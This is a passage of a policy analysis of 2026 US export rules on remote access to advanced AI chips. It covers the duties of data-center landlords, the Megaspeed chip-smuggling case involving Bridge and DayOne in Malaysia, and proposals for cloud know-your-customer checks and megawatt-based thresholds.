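The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipment.

The interim final rule's central provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips and that it provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Compute is significant if the chips serving those companies have a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000.

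TPP is the measure that BIS already uses to classify AI chips. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = speed × bit length

For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. For a GB200 at 5 petaflops, it is 5,000 × 8, or 40,000. The table compares the threshold with the power a landlord can measure for the servers or racks alone.

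| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Power of those chips | Share of a full 18 MW hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | About 760 | 1.0 MW | 5% |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 0.55 MW | 3% |

Three hundred GB200s fill little more than four racks. In its 2025 guidance, BIS asks suppliers to apply extra scrutiny starting at 10 MW, so the new threshold is ten to eighteen times lower in power. But the new threshold counts only chips that serve companies from the restricted countries, which makes it much harder for a landlord to apply. Even a landlord with a good estimate of the total number of chips can't tell whether customers from China are using 2% or 20% of them.

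The threshold covers a single data center or several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The tenant in an earlier example spreads its H100s over nine landlords' buildings. If it runs the nine sites as one system, it has to add them together. If it runs them separately, it could apparently rent 700 chips at each site to Chinese companies, 6,300 in all, and stay below the threshold at every site. None of the landlords could tell which the tenant was doing.

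A change in who uses a chip, or for what purpose, can require a license even if the chip stays in its rack, because such a change is an in-country transfer under the EAR. A neocloud that buys chips to serve banks in Singapore and later rents 1,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai may therefore need a license for the change. The requirement applies even if whoever holds the chips by then took no part in the original sale. If the neocloud goes ahead without a required license and the landlord finds out, General Prohibition Ten applies to the landlord again.

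The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made goods if American parts make up only a small share of their value. Morrison Foerster says companies can't use that exemption under this rule if they know about the prohibited use, so putting an American chip in a foreign server doesn't take it outside the rule. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt from the new license requirement because BIS considers them a smaller security threat.

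### Dates, and five countries where most chips now need a license

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already provided significant compute to companies from the restricted countries have 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

That phrase matters to landlords because General Prohibition Ten depends on a violation. If continuing to serve a Chinese customer without a license after February 17 is itself a violation, a landlord that knows about it can no longer lawfully store or service the chips. If the only consequence is that BIS refuses the data center new chips, the landlord could lawfully keep the old ones running. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".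 A landlord with such a tenant should get legal advice before relying on BIS's May 2026 assurance, which was for a different requirement.

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these five because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Chips destined for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

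The exemption depends on the company that receives or uses the chips, so the landlord's nationality shouldn't matter. An American tenant can qualify in a Malaysian landlord's building, but a Malaysian neocloud doesn't qualify merely by renting from an American landlord. A supplier might want to name the American landlord as the consignee because the chips are delivered to its building. The landlord should refuse, because it won't buy or use the chips and could be held responsible for a false document.

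Landlords in these five countries also have a new problem when a tenant stops paying, because the rule can then apply to them directly. A landlord that seized the tenant's GPUs and sold them to another local company would be transferring controlled chips within the country, and would probably need a license. The same applies to a lender that takes over the chips as collateral.

### Is a landlord a "data center"?

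BIS says in its summary of the rule that "data centers, foreign foundries, and chip exporters" must investigate their customers thoroughly and check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through other companies. The summary doesn't distinguish between the company that owns the building and the company that runs the chips in it, so the text supports two readings.

On the narrow reading, a data center is a company that supplies computing. The summary describes the targets as overseas data centers that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute", and a landlord supplies no compute. In its 2025 policy statement, BIS gives "data center providers" as an example of IaaS providers, which suggests it thinks of data centers as companies that rent out their own hardware. According to Wiley's alert, BIS held for 17 years that even renting out computing power was not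 subject to the EAR, so it would be strange for the agency to extend the rules to floor space and electricity without saying so plainly.

The broad reading relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. A data center is a building, and the new license requirement concerns chips used in one. If the company that operates the building has to perform due diligence on "customers", a colocation company would have to check its tenants. Morrison Foerster lists data-center operators separately from cloud and computing infrastructure providers among the companies that should promptly review their customer checks, contracts and enforcement risk. The firm is advising caution, not concluding that landlords need a license, but its advice gives operators little reason to assume that the rule doesn't apply to them.

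What counts as the data center also affects whether the threshold is met. Suppose two neoclouds lease separate cages in the same building, and each rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies. Each provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the whole building is the data center, their combined 15.8 million exceeds the threshold, and the rule could apply to both. Only the landlord deals with both neoclouds, and it can't see who their customers are.

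The narrow reading of the license requirement seems better, since the landlord neither transfers the chips nor provides compute. Under that reading, a landlord would still have to stop if it knew of a violation, and suppliers would still want its attestation. It might also face pressure even if it committed no violation itself. BIS warns that it may add foreign persons involved in evading the rule to the Entity List, which it used in its action against Megaspeed. A foreign landlord on that list would struggle to buy American switches, cooling controls or spare parts.

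Landlords can use the comment period to ask BIS for a clear answer. Congress could also change the law through the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it has implications for data-center operators, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026).

### Writing the rules into the lease

A landlord can ask for most of this information in the contract without waiting for BIS. Landlords in the United States commonly make tenants promise that they are not on a sanctions list and will obey the law, but these promises don't reveal a tenant's ultimate parent or whether the tenant rents chips to companies in China. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises American developers and operators to reduce the risk from foreign adversaries at every stage of a project, partly because their buildings house controlled chips.

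The assurances that BIS recommends for chip sales convert easily into lease terms. BIS suggests that suppliers obtain from each customer the location of its headquarters and ultimate parent, a signed certification, and a promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to its own customers. A lease could combine these assurances with the audit rights that Morgan Lewis advises parties to define, along the following lines.

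| Clause | What the tenant agrees to | What the landlord can check |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | It has named its ultimate parent, and nobody exported the chips illegally | The parent, from company records, if these are public and honest |
| Regular certification | It provides less than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, or has a license | Very little without an audit |
| Notice | It will report a new owner, a government inquiry or the removal of servers | Removals, from dock records |
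| Audit | An independent auditor may inspect serial numbers and customer accounts | Whether the auditor found a breach |
| Suspension and termination | The landlord may cut power or end the lease if the tenant is listed, refuses to answer or breaks a warranty | The listing and the refusal |

A neocloud won't want its landlord to see its customer list, particularly if the landlord also leases to its competitors. An independent auditor can instead compare the list with ownership records and tell the landlord only whether the neocloud's certification was accurate. The auditor, like the neocloud itself, may still miss a Chinese company using a front company in a third country.

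The termination clause needs the most careful drafting. If it requires a proved violation, the landlord may have to wait years for a court ruling, while General Prohibition Ten applies as soon as the landlord is aware of a high probability of a violation. If any rumor is enough, a tenant that has borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars to buy GPUs will find it hard to satisfy its lender. A workable compromise would let the landlord suspend power after BIS sends a written notice or the tenant misses a deadline for answering a specific question. The contract should also bar the tenant and its lender from removing the chips while BIS considers a request for permission, since a lien waiver might otherwise oblige the landlord to allow the removal.

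A warranty doesn't transfer the landlord's liability under the EAR to the tenant. It may allow the landlord to recover its losses, and it is evidence that the landlord asked and received a plausible answer. That evidence loses its value if the landlord has other facts that contradict the answer. A landlord that collects certifications and files them unread could be worse off than one that never asked, because BIS could point to warning signs in the landlord's records.

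Tenants may have already accepted similar restrictions when they bought the chips. NVIDIA reportedly limits how much business its customers may do with Chinese companies, and a tenant that breaks this rule risks its future supply of chips. The rule is a private agreement between NVIDIA and the tenant, so the landlord has no right to enforce it. But the landlord can make compliance a condition of the lease and require the tenant to disclose if NVIDIA stops supplying it.

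## What happened when landlords removed Megaspeed?

In 2026 two landlords in Malaysia moved to remove Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that US officials suspect of smuggling NVIDIA chips to China. Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February that it had replaced Megaspeed, and in November DayOne began ending its contracts with Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. Both acted after the US government had started investigating, and both had lenders to reassure. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has publicly explained what happened to the chips in Bridge's data halls.

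### The largest chip buyer in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a copy of a New York Times investigation. In less than three years, it became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of NVIDIA hardware. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarizes Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Bloomberg examined. The records show imports of at least $4.6 billion and 136,000 GPUs by November 2025. More than half came from NVIDIA's Blackwell line, which includes the GB200. Megaspeed rents the chips at many of its sites to the Chinese company Alibaba.

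US officials want to know whether Megaspeed shipped chips to China without a license and whether it is really a Chinese company. If it is, exporters may have needed a license even to deliver advanced chips to its halls in Malaysia. Renting chips to Alibaba over a network was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, so it doesn't prove either accusation.

Megaspeed's ownership remains unresolved. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. NVIDIA has said that Megaspeed is fully owned and operated outside China and has no Chinese shareholders.

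The suspicion of smuggling comes largely from a gap between what Megaspeed imported and what visitors found in its data centers. Cryptopolitan reports that NVIDIA's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs there. They also inspected separate warehouses, but NVIDIA declined to say whether the chips stored there made up the difference. In a statement to Tom's Hardware for *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025), NVIDIA said its visits had found "no evidence of diversion" and confirmed that the GPUs were where they should be. NVIDIA had sold most of these chips through other companies and had an obvious interest in finding no diversion. It had also reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list six months earlier, so it may have been less confident in private.

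In the two Malaysian leases that have become public, Megaspeed had 68.4 MW earmarked at Bridge and Speedmatrix had 18 MW at DayOne, for a total of 86.4 MW. If all 136,000 GPUs were H100s, their servers alone would need about 173 MW, twice as much. The remaining GPUs could have been in other leased halls, in storage or in China, and some of the 136,000 may have been models that use less power. Neither landlord could have made this comparison from its own records, because each knew only its own lease. US officials did notice that Megaspeed's imports didn't match its disclosed data-center capacity.

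### Sealed crates and empty racks

The first known physical evidence came in late 2024, when US inspectors from BIS visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia. Servers that should have been running were still sealed in shipping crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Crated servers are suspicious but can have an innocent explanation, such as a data hall that isn't ready. If these were in a leased hall, the landlord's staff could have seen the crates, and its meters would have shown little or no load. There is no public sign that a landlord noticed the crates or the low load, or told BIS.

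Similarly, Indonesian police found server racks but no GPUs when they searched the premises of Megaspeed's Indonesian unit in early 2026. The racks looked as if nobody had ever unpacked or used them. The police searched at the request of the FBI, which was trying to trace the company's chips, according to a senior Indonesian official quoted anonymously by Soeriaatmadja (2026) in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*.

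The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's NVIDIA hardware had probably passed through Indonesia and that investigators believe much of it went on to China, possibly by private jet. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and the police declined to comment. It is hard to reconcile with what NVIDIA saw in Malaysia, where Bridge's halls were Megaspeed's largest site by far and held vast quantities of its servers in the fall of 2025. Both accounts could be partly true if chips moved between the two countries, but nobody has published records that would settle the question.

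In Indonesia, Megaspeed's staff worked from the Jakarta office of MettaDC, a data-center company. A MettaDC employee told Soeriaatmadja that Megaspeed also rents space in a data center owned by another operator, PT HDC, in the Jababeka industrial estate about 45 km away. It isn't clear whether police found the racks in the office or the data center. If they were in the data center, PT HDC had a tenant that was renting space but using almost no power. That would have been a reason to ask questions, though many tenants lease space long before their servers arrive.

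Singapore police confirmed their own investigation into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", as quoted in MEXC's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. By December 2025 they had detained Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, for questioning and restricted her travel, then released her while she continued to assist them. Malaysia's trade ministry said that month that it had no clear evidence of violations, and Megaspeed stayed in its Malaysian data halls.

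### Bridge Data Centres and its banks

Bridge, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, had borrowed $2.8 billion for a data center in Malaysia. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup each committed about $120 million of that, according to The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026). The data center had service contracts with Megaspeed, and its clients also included ByteDance, the Chinese creator of TikTok.

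By January, at least nine bankers at global lenders had privately raised concerns about deals that would give Chinese users remote access to advanced chips, and one Western bank had refused to finance a Malaysian data-center operator because of a link to China. When asked about Megaspeed, Bridge said it was "not in a position to divulge customer information".

A month later Bridge told the lenders behind the $2.8 billion loan in a letter that Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles, had taken over all 68.4 MW earmarked for Megaspeed. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the letter. Bridge gave no reason. It may have wanted to avoid American scrutiny, since the US investigation of Megaspeed had been public since October 2025. The reason may also have been commercial, for example if Megaspeed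 no longer needed the space.

Bridge approached banks for more capital around the time it sent the letter, which suggests that financing concerns influenced its decision. In March it was discussing $6 billion for an expansion into Thailand and trying to increase an existing loan for Malaysia to at least $5 billion. Lenders want steady rent from reliable tenants, and a US government investigation of a tenant puts that rent at risk.

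Banks also have a legal reason to care, because General Prohibition Ten covers financing as well as storage and can therefore apply to lenders. A loan for a building is further removed from the chips than a loan to buy them, but an American bank would rather avoid the risk that such a loan is covered. After Bridge removed Megaspeed, the US banks that had lent to its Malaysian data center tightened the language of their loan documents to reduce the risk from possible violations of US law, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg article. The new wording isn't public, and could range from a general promise to obey the law to a right to demand repayment if a tenant is blacklisted.

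Cutting off Megaspeed seems to have cost Bridge little, because another tenant took over all the capacity. A landlord with no replacement would have had to weigh the risk from the tenant against months of empty halls while repaying its own loans. Bridge's decision is therefore little evidence of how landlords would act when demand for space is low.

### The Entity List and Malaysia's notice

*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments announced in mid-November 2026 that the Justice Department had taken the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. US officials had been investigating the company since 2024.

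On November 23, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They include Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia, along with companies in Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS will by default deny licenses to supply any of the seven. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred.

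General Prohibition Ten applies when someone knows of a violation, but BIS had announced only a risk of one. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, not the leasing of floor space. A landlord could therefore argue that it may keep a listed tenant, as long as it doesn't provide controlled items such as replacement GPUs or American network switches. But the listing is about as strong a red flag as a landlord can get, and a landlord that ignored it would struggle to claim it didn't know if the government later proved smuggling.

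Malaysia went further the next day. Its trade ministry announced that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, the country's investment promotion agency, would send a notice to every data-center operator. The notice would advise them "not to host, lease space to, (or) provide services to" the seven companies, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. This wording directly describes a landlord's business, which the Entity List does not. Eleven months earlier, the same ministry had seen no clear evidence of a violation. The American decision had changed the situation by November, and the ministry said it would not let Malaysia become "a channel to circumvent export controls".

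The notice is worded as advice, so it isn't clear what would happen to an operator that ignored it. It still makes compliance easier for a willing landlord, who can cite it to a tenant as an official reason and knows that competitors have received the same advice. But the notice covers only seven names, which leaves out the hardest part of the job, recognizing a newly formed company with the same owners.

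### DayOne's 90 days

DayOne, another landlord based in Singapore, began telling its lenders on November 24 that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 MW in Malaysia, enough to run up to about 14,100 H100s. That was the day after BIS filed the rule and the same day as Malaysia's announcement. This account comes from unnamed people in a Bloomberg report, which Free Malaysia Today carried in *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). DayOne didn't respond to questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (Coglianese, 2026).

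DayOne had several reasons to act. BIS had listed its tenant, Megaspeed, by name, and Malaysia had advised every operator to stop serving the company. DayOne also wanted to sell shares in the United States. Its multibillion-dollar listing was on hold, and investors would not reconsider until it cut all links to Megaspeed, according to people cited in *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. DayOne was once the international affiliate of GDS, a Chinese data-center operator, so American investors may have had questions about its ties to China even without Megaspeed.

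These pressures arrived at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The earlier period is more informative. The New York Times named Speedmatrix in its October 2025 investigation, and Bridge had replaced Megaspeed by February 2026. If DayOne's lease was already running by then, DayOne kept the tenant through months of public accusations and began to cut it off only after the listing.

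DayOne told the banks it would formally end the relationship within 90 days. If that period began on November 24, it ends on February 22. The November rule's grace period for existing services to Chinese companies ends five days earlier, on February 17. A license under the rule would not take Speedmatrix off the Entity List, and whether Speedmatrix may keep using its chips elsewhere does not depend on the lease.

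Ninety days is a long time from a regulator's perspective because it lets Speedmatrix finish its customers' work, pack its servers and find another site for them, unless DayOne or a government stops it. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that anyone had shut off the power or barred Speedmatrix from removing equipment.

### Where the chips went

The most important gap in the record is what happened to the servers that NVIDIA had seen in Bridge's halls. Bloomberg raised the question in a report that Free Malaysia Today carried in April 2026. NVIDIA wouldn't say whether it knew of the change or had visited recently. Bain Capital, Bridge and Zenlayer declined to comment, and Megaspeed didn't respond. There was still no public answer in early December.

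| Place | Last public information about the chips | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, Malaysia, 68.4 MW | NVIDIA saw vast quantities of servers in fall 2025 | Zenlayer has the capacity, and the servers' location is unknown |
| DayOne, Malaysia, 18 MW | No public count | The tenant has until about late February 2027 |
| Megaspeed's premises in Indonesia | Police found racks but no GPUs in early 2026 | Unknown |
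| Megaspeed's warehouses | NVIDIA inspected them in 2025 but gave no total | Unknown |

The servers at Bridge may have stayed in place if Zenlayer leased or bought them, which would have avoided moving tonnes of equipment. Megaspeed could also have moved them to another hall or put them in storage, or someone could have shipped them to China. No public evidence favors any of these explanations. The number of servers is also uncertain, because 68.4 MW was the capacity earmarked for Megaspeed, and the halls may not have been full.

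Bridge probably knows more. Its dock records should show whether and when the servers left, and its circuit meters would show when they stopped drawing power. Investigators may already have those records, which would give them a date, a carrier and a number of crates to start from, though not necessarily where the trucks went.

The November measures make it harder for Speedmatrix to relocate or sell its chips. Every data-center operator in Malaysia should have received the notice, and selling the chips to another local company would probably require a US license. Moving them to a different hall may not require one if the owner, users and purpose stay the same. Bridge removed Megaspeed before any of these measures existed, so anyone who moved its servers would have faced fewer obstacles.

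A company can also avoid landlords by building its own data center. Baxtel's *MSFusion Johor Campus*, an industry directory entry, describes a planned 300 MW site in the Malaysian state of Johor and names Megaspeed as its operator. That is about three and a half times the combined capacity of the Bridge and DayOne leases. MSFusion is now on the Entity List too, so it would struggle to equip the site with American technology. But if Megaspeed had finished the site before the listing, there would have been no landlord to remove it.

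### What one case can show

Megaspeed's landlords were willing to drop a large tenant once officials had identified it. Bridge acted after the investigation became public, without waiting for a charge or a listing, and DayOne acted within a day of the listing. Most of the pressure seems to have come from lenders and investors, and it would have been weaker on a landlord with no foreign loans and no plans to sell shares in New York.

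There is no public evidence that either landlord discovered the problem. The known clues came from BIS inspectors, Indonesian police, customs records and journalists. The landlords may still have noticed something and helped investigators in confidence. News reports also usually miss cases where a landlord turns away a suspicious applicant.

The crates and unused racks are the best reason to think a landlord could have noticed something earlier. Both are visible without opening a server, and the power meters should show almost no electricity use from either. Whether a landlord could have raised the alarm depends on which buildings the equipment was in, what the staff there saw and whether the tenant had a believable explanation for the delay, none of which is public.

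## What would cloud know-your-customer rules require of a landlord?

Both Malaysian landlords dropped Megaspeed only after US officials had begun investigating it. A know-your-customer rule would make a landlord look into a tenant before the first server arrives. The two American proposals considered here, the Commerce Department's from 2024 and Egan and Heim's from 2023, are mainly for companies that rent out computing. A landlord could meet most of their requirements about who a customer is, but not those about what a customer computes. A rule for landlords would also need a size threshold in megawatts instead of calculations.

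### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

Foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. In response, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, combines the two requirements.

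Each provider would run a customer identification program to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, defined as individuals who own at least 25% of it or substantially control it. Providers would have to verify these details only for foreign customers and foreign owners. They could choose their own methods, as long as these led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.

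Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS would publish the technical conditions a model must meet to be covered, and update them as the technology changed. A provider that should have known about such a training run and failed to report it could face penalties.

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The reports on training runs lost their legal basis when Biden's order ended in January 2025. The identity checks rest on Trump's separate 2021 order, so the department could presumably still finalize that requirement. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). The bill would be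 less useful if these reports were already compulsory.

Outside the United States, export controls now impose some of the same requirements. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says the November rule requires overseas data centers to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. If a data center starts providing such companies with significant compute only after its chips arrive, BIS requires a license from the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The phrase "other party making the transfer" suggests that the duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, which a landlord normally doesn't, though it may own the data center.

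### Does colocation fit the IaaS definition?

The 2024 proposal defines an IaaS product as one that "provides processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run software it chooses. Under this definition, the customer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware".

Colocation doesn't fit this definition. A landlord supplies floor space, electricity and cooling, which can't run software until the tenant brings a computer. The tenant also controls its own hardware, unlike the customer in the definition. "Storage" here means space for data, not for servers.

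Some landlords sell internet access, which comes closest to meeting the definition because "networks" are on its list, but a customer can't run its software on an internet connection alone. A landlord that also rents out its own servers would be an IaaS provider for that part of its business, since the definition includes "dedicated" machines that serve a single customer. Its other tenants, who bring their own machines, would still fall outside the rule.

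BIS's explanation supports this reading. BIS excludes companies that only register domain names because they provide no computing resource, and the same reasoning would exclude a company that only leases space. BIS estimated that the rule could affect about 25 direct providers, or up to 1,837 firms if every telecommunications reseller in the country also resold cloud services. Neither figure includes data-center landlords as a group.

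BIS would therefore need a new definition to reach landlords, perhaps "a company that supplies space and power for computers it does not own". It would also need to decide which countries' landlords to include. The 2024 proposal applies only to US persons and explicitly excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A rule that covered landlords on the same terms would have missed both Bridge and DayOne.

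### Egan and Heim's wider reading

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for AI from the start. It requires detailed checks only above a threshold of total computation, whereas the 2024 proposal would cover every account, however small. They suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They also proposed combining the two approaches, with light checks on all cloud customers under the 2021 order and thorough ones above the threshold.

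The thorough checks go well beyond those in the 2024 proposal. A provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, its tax number and the names of its directors and board members. It would also collect each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. BIS considered national identification numbers too burdensome to require.

Egan and Heim's broader definition of "compute provider" would include a company's in-house computing if it has "the ability to go above the designated threshold". This test depends on the equipment's capacity, since a company doesn't bill itself for chip-hours. The government could apply the same test to a leased hall.

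Egan and Heim thought the president would probably have to issue a new order to cover companies other than cloud providers. Even if "compute provider" could include a landlord, the Commerce Department would probably need new legal authority to regulate one under their scheme.

### Where the Remote Access Security Act stands

Congress could give the Commerce Department more authority over remote use. The existing export-control statute doesn't explicitly address remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country that the department can already control.

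The *Remote Access Security Act* that the House passed on January 12, 2026 defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item "through a network connection" from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It isn't limited to chips abroad, so it could cover a company in Shanghai that uses GPUs in Virginia.

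The bill doesn't require customer checks, so the department would have to add them in later regulations. It's unclear whether those could cover landlords, because a landlord gives its tenant physical access to a building, and it is the tenant who gives customers access to the chips. But the bill lets the department control the provision of remote access, which it defines to include access on a "negligent" basis. A landlord that sells a tenant its internet connection would want the regulations to say that this alone doesn't count as providing remote access.

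The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons had introduced that companion, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), on December 17, 2025. The House bill has not become law. In mid-November 2026, ABC News reported that the House had passed it but mentioned no Senate vote.

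### Which duties a landlord could take over

The table combines the main duties from both models. "Portable" means a landlord could do much the same as a cloud company, and "impossible" means the landlord lacks the information to do so, even if it wants to help.

| Duty | Cloud company | Landlord | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Collects company details, payment source and IP addresses | Collects the same details except IP addresses, plus the names of people who enter | Portable |
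| Beneficial ownership | Names people with 25% or substantial control | Does the same, and asks where the ultimate parent is based | Portable |
| Stated use | Asks what the computing is for | Asks which chips are coming, how many, and whether the tenant will rent them out | Portable with changes |
| Size threshold | Counts calculations | Uses the megawatts in the lease | Portable with changes |
| Monitoring | Tracks chip-hours and patterns of use | Tracks power, deliveries and removals | Portable with changes |
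| Reporting a suspicious customer | Gives the customer's name and the reason | Does the same for a tenant | Portable |
| Reporting a large training run | Names the customer and reports the run | Can't reliably identify a run | Impossible |
| Identifying remote users | Checks its own customers | Has no accounts to check | Impossible |
| Record keeping | Keeps identity records for two years after the account closes | Keeps them after the last equipment leaves, with dock and power records | Portable |
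| Refusal of service | Refuses or closes the account | Refuses the lease, or later cuts the power | Portable with changes |

Landlords should find identity checks fairly easy, because a company that wants several megawatts negotiates a contract and often waits months for the space, while a cloud customer may open an account in minutes. BIS asked in 2024 whether cloud companies should be able to give customers access before verifying them. A landlord would have little need for such an exception, because it can finish its checks while it prepares the space.

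The ownership question also needs to cover where the tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider identifies individuals who have a 25% stake or substantial control, whereas the export rules depend on where the ultimate parent is based. Suppose a listed company in Shanghai owns all of a tenant, and no individual holds more than 5% of the listed company. Nobody meets the 25% test, even though the export rules cover companies like this tenant. The substantial-control test might identify the chief executive, but asking for the ultimate parent's headquarters is simpler.

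A landlord can ask a tenant about use but can't check an answer such as "We will train medical models". An answer such as "We will install 80 racks of GB200s and rent them to other companies" is more useful. The landlord can check the first half against deliveries and power readings, and it learns from the second half that it has to ask about remote users.

Egan and Heim want cloud providers to monitor whether a customer's use still fits its stated purpose, and to notice, for example, if a customer that described serving users appears to be training a model. A landlord would instead compare the equipment with the lease application. If the tenant declared 80 racks and 120 arrive, the landlord could ask what the other 40 are for.

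Egan and Heim's high-risk profiles need similar editing. A landlord can check whether a tenant is on the Entity List, whether its directors have strong ties to a country of concern, and whether the source of its money is unclear. It usually can't detect logins from such a country or large data transfers to one. BIS also asked in 2024 whether providers should have to report warning signs to the government. A landlord's report could simply state the tenant's name, the contracted power, and what the tenant failed to explain.

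The two-year limit on records is short for chip smuggling, as the length of the Megaspeed investigation shows. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years, which would also be a better period for a landlord's dock records. Power readings at 15-minute intervals take up little space, so keeping them for five years should be easy.

The duty to refuse service changes most after a tenant moves in. Under the 2024 proposal, a US cloud company would have to end its relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller wasn't running proper customer checks. If a landlord had to remove a tenant's servers within 30 days, it could lose evidence, and General Prohibition Ten might forbid it to move the chips. A workable rule would require the landlord to stop new deliveries immediately, cut the power when BIS orders it, and leave the servers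 in place.

The 2024 proposal also includes "special measures", which would let the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons or people in particular countries. A landlord could easily follow an order that named its tenant. Malaysia's notice about Megaspeed and six other companies worked in much the same way.

### Why the threshold has to be in megawatts

Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies set warnings for when a customer's computing reaches, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A landlord can only roughly estimate a tenant's total computing from its power draw, but both sides know the amount of power fixed in the lease before any chip arrives.

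To choose a threshold in megawatts, a regulator has to work out how much computing that power could support. The earlier formulas for converting power into chips and chips into calculations combine into:

t = C × p / (P × s × m)

Here t is the time, C the number of calculations, p the power per chip, P the power in use, s each chip's peak speed and m the share of that speed the software achieves. The 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 calculations is still a convenient benchmark.

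A 10 MW data hall, the size at which BIS already asks chip suppliers for extra scrutiny, could hold about 5,450 chips if filled with GB200 racks at 1.83 kW per chip. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 calculations per second in 16-bit formats, half its speed in the 8-bit format used earlier. At 40% utilization, the hall would do about 5.45 × 10^18 calculations per second and need about 212 days to reach 10^26 calculations.

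The next table varies the chip, the number format and the utilization. It includes only server or rack power, so a real hall with separate storage and network equipment would take somewhat longer.

| Chips in 10 MW | Days at 30% | Days at 40% | Days at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,840 H100s, 16-bit | 492 | 369 | 295 |
| 5,450 GB200s, 16-bit | 283 | 212 | 170 |
| 5,450 GB200s, 8-bit | 142 | 106 | 85 |

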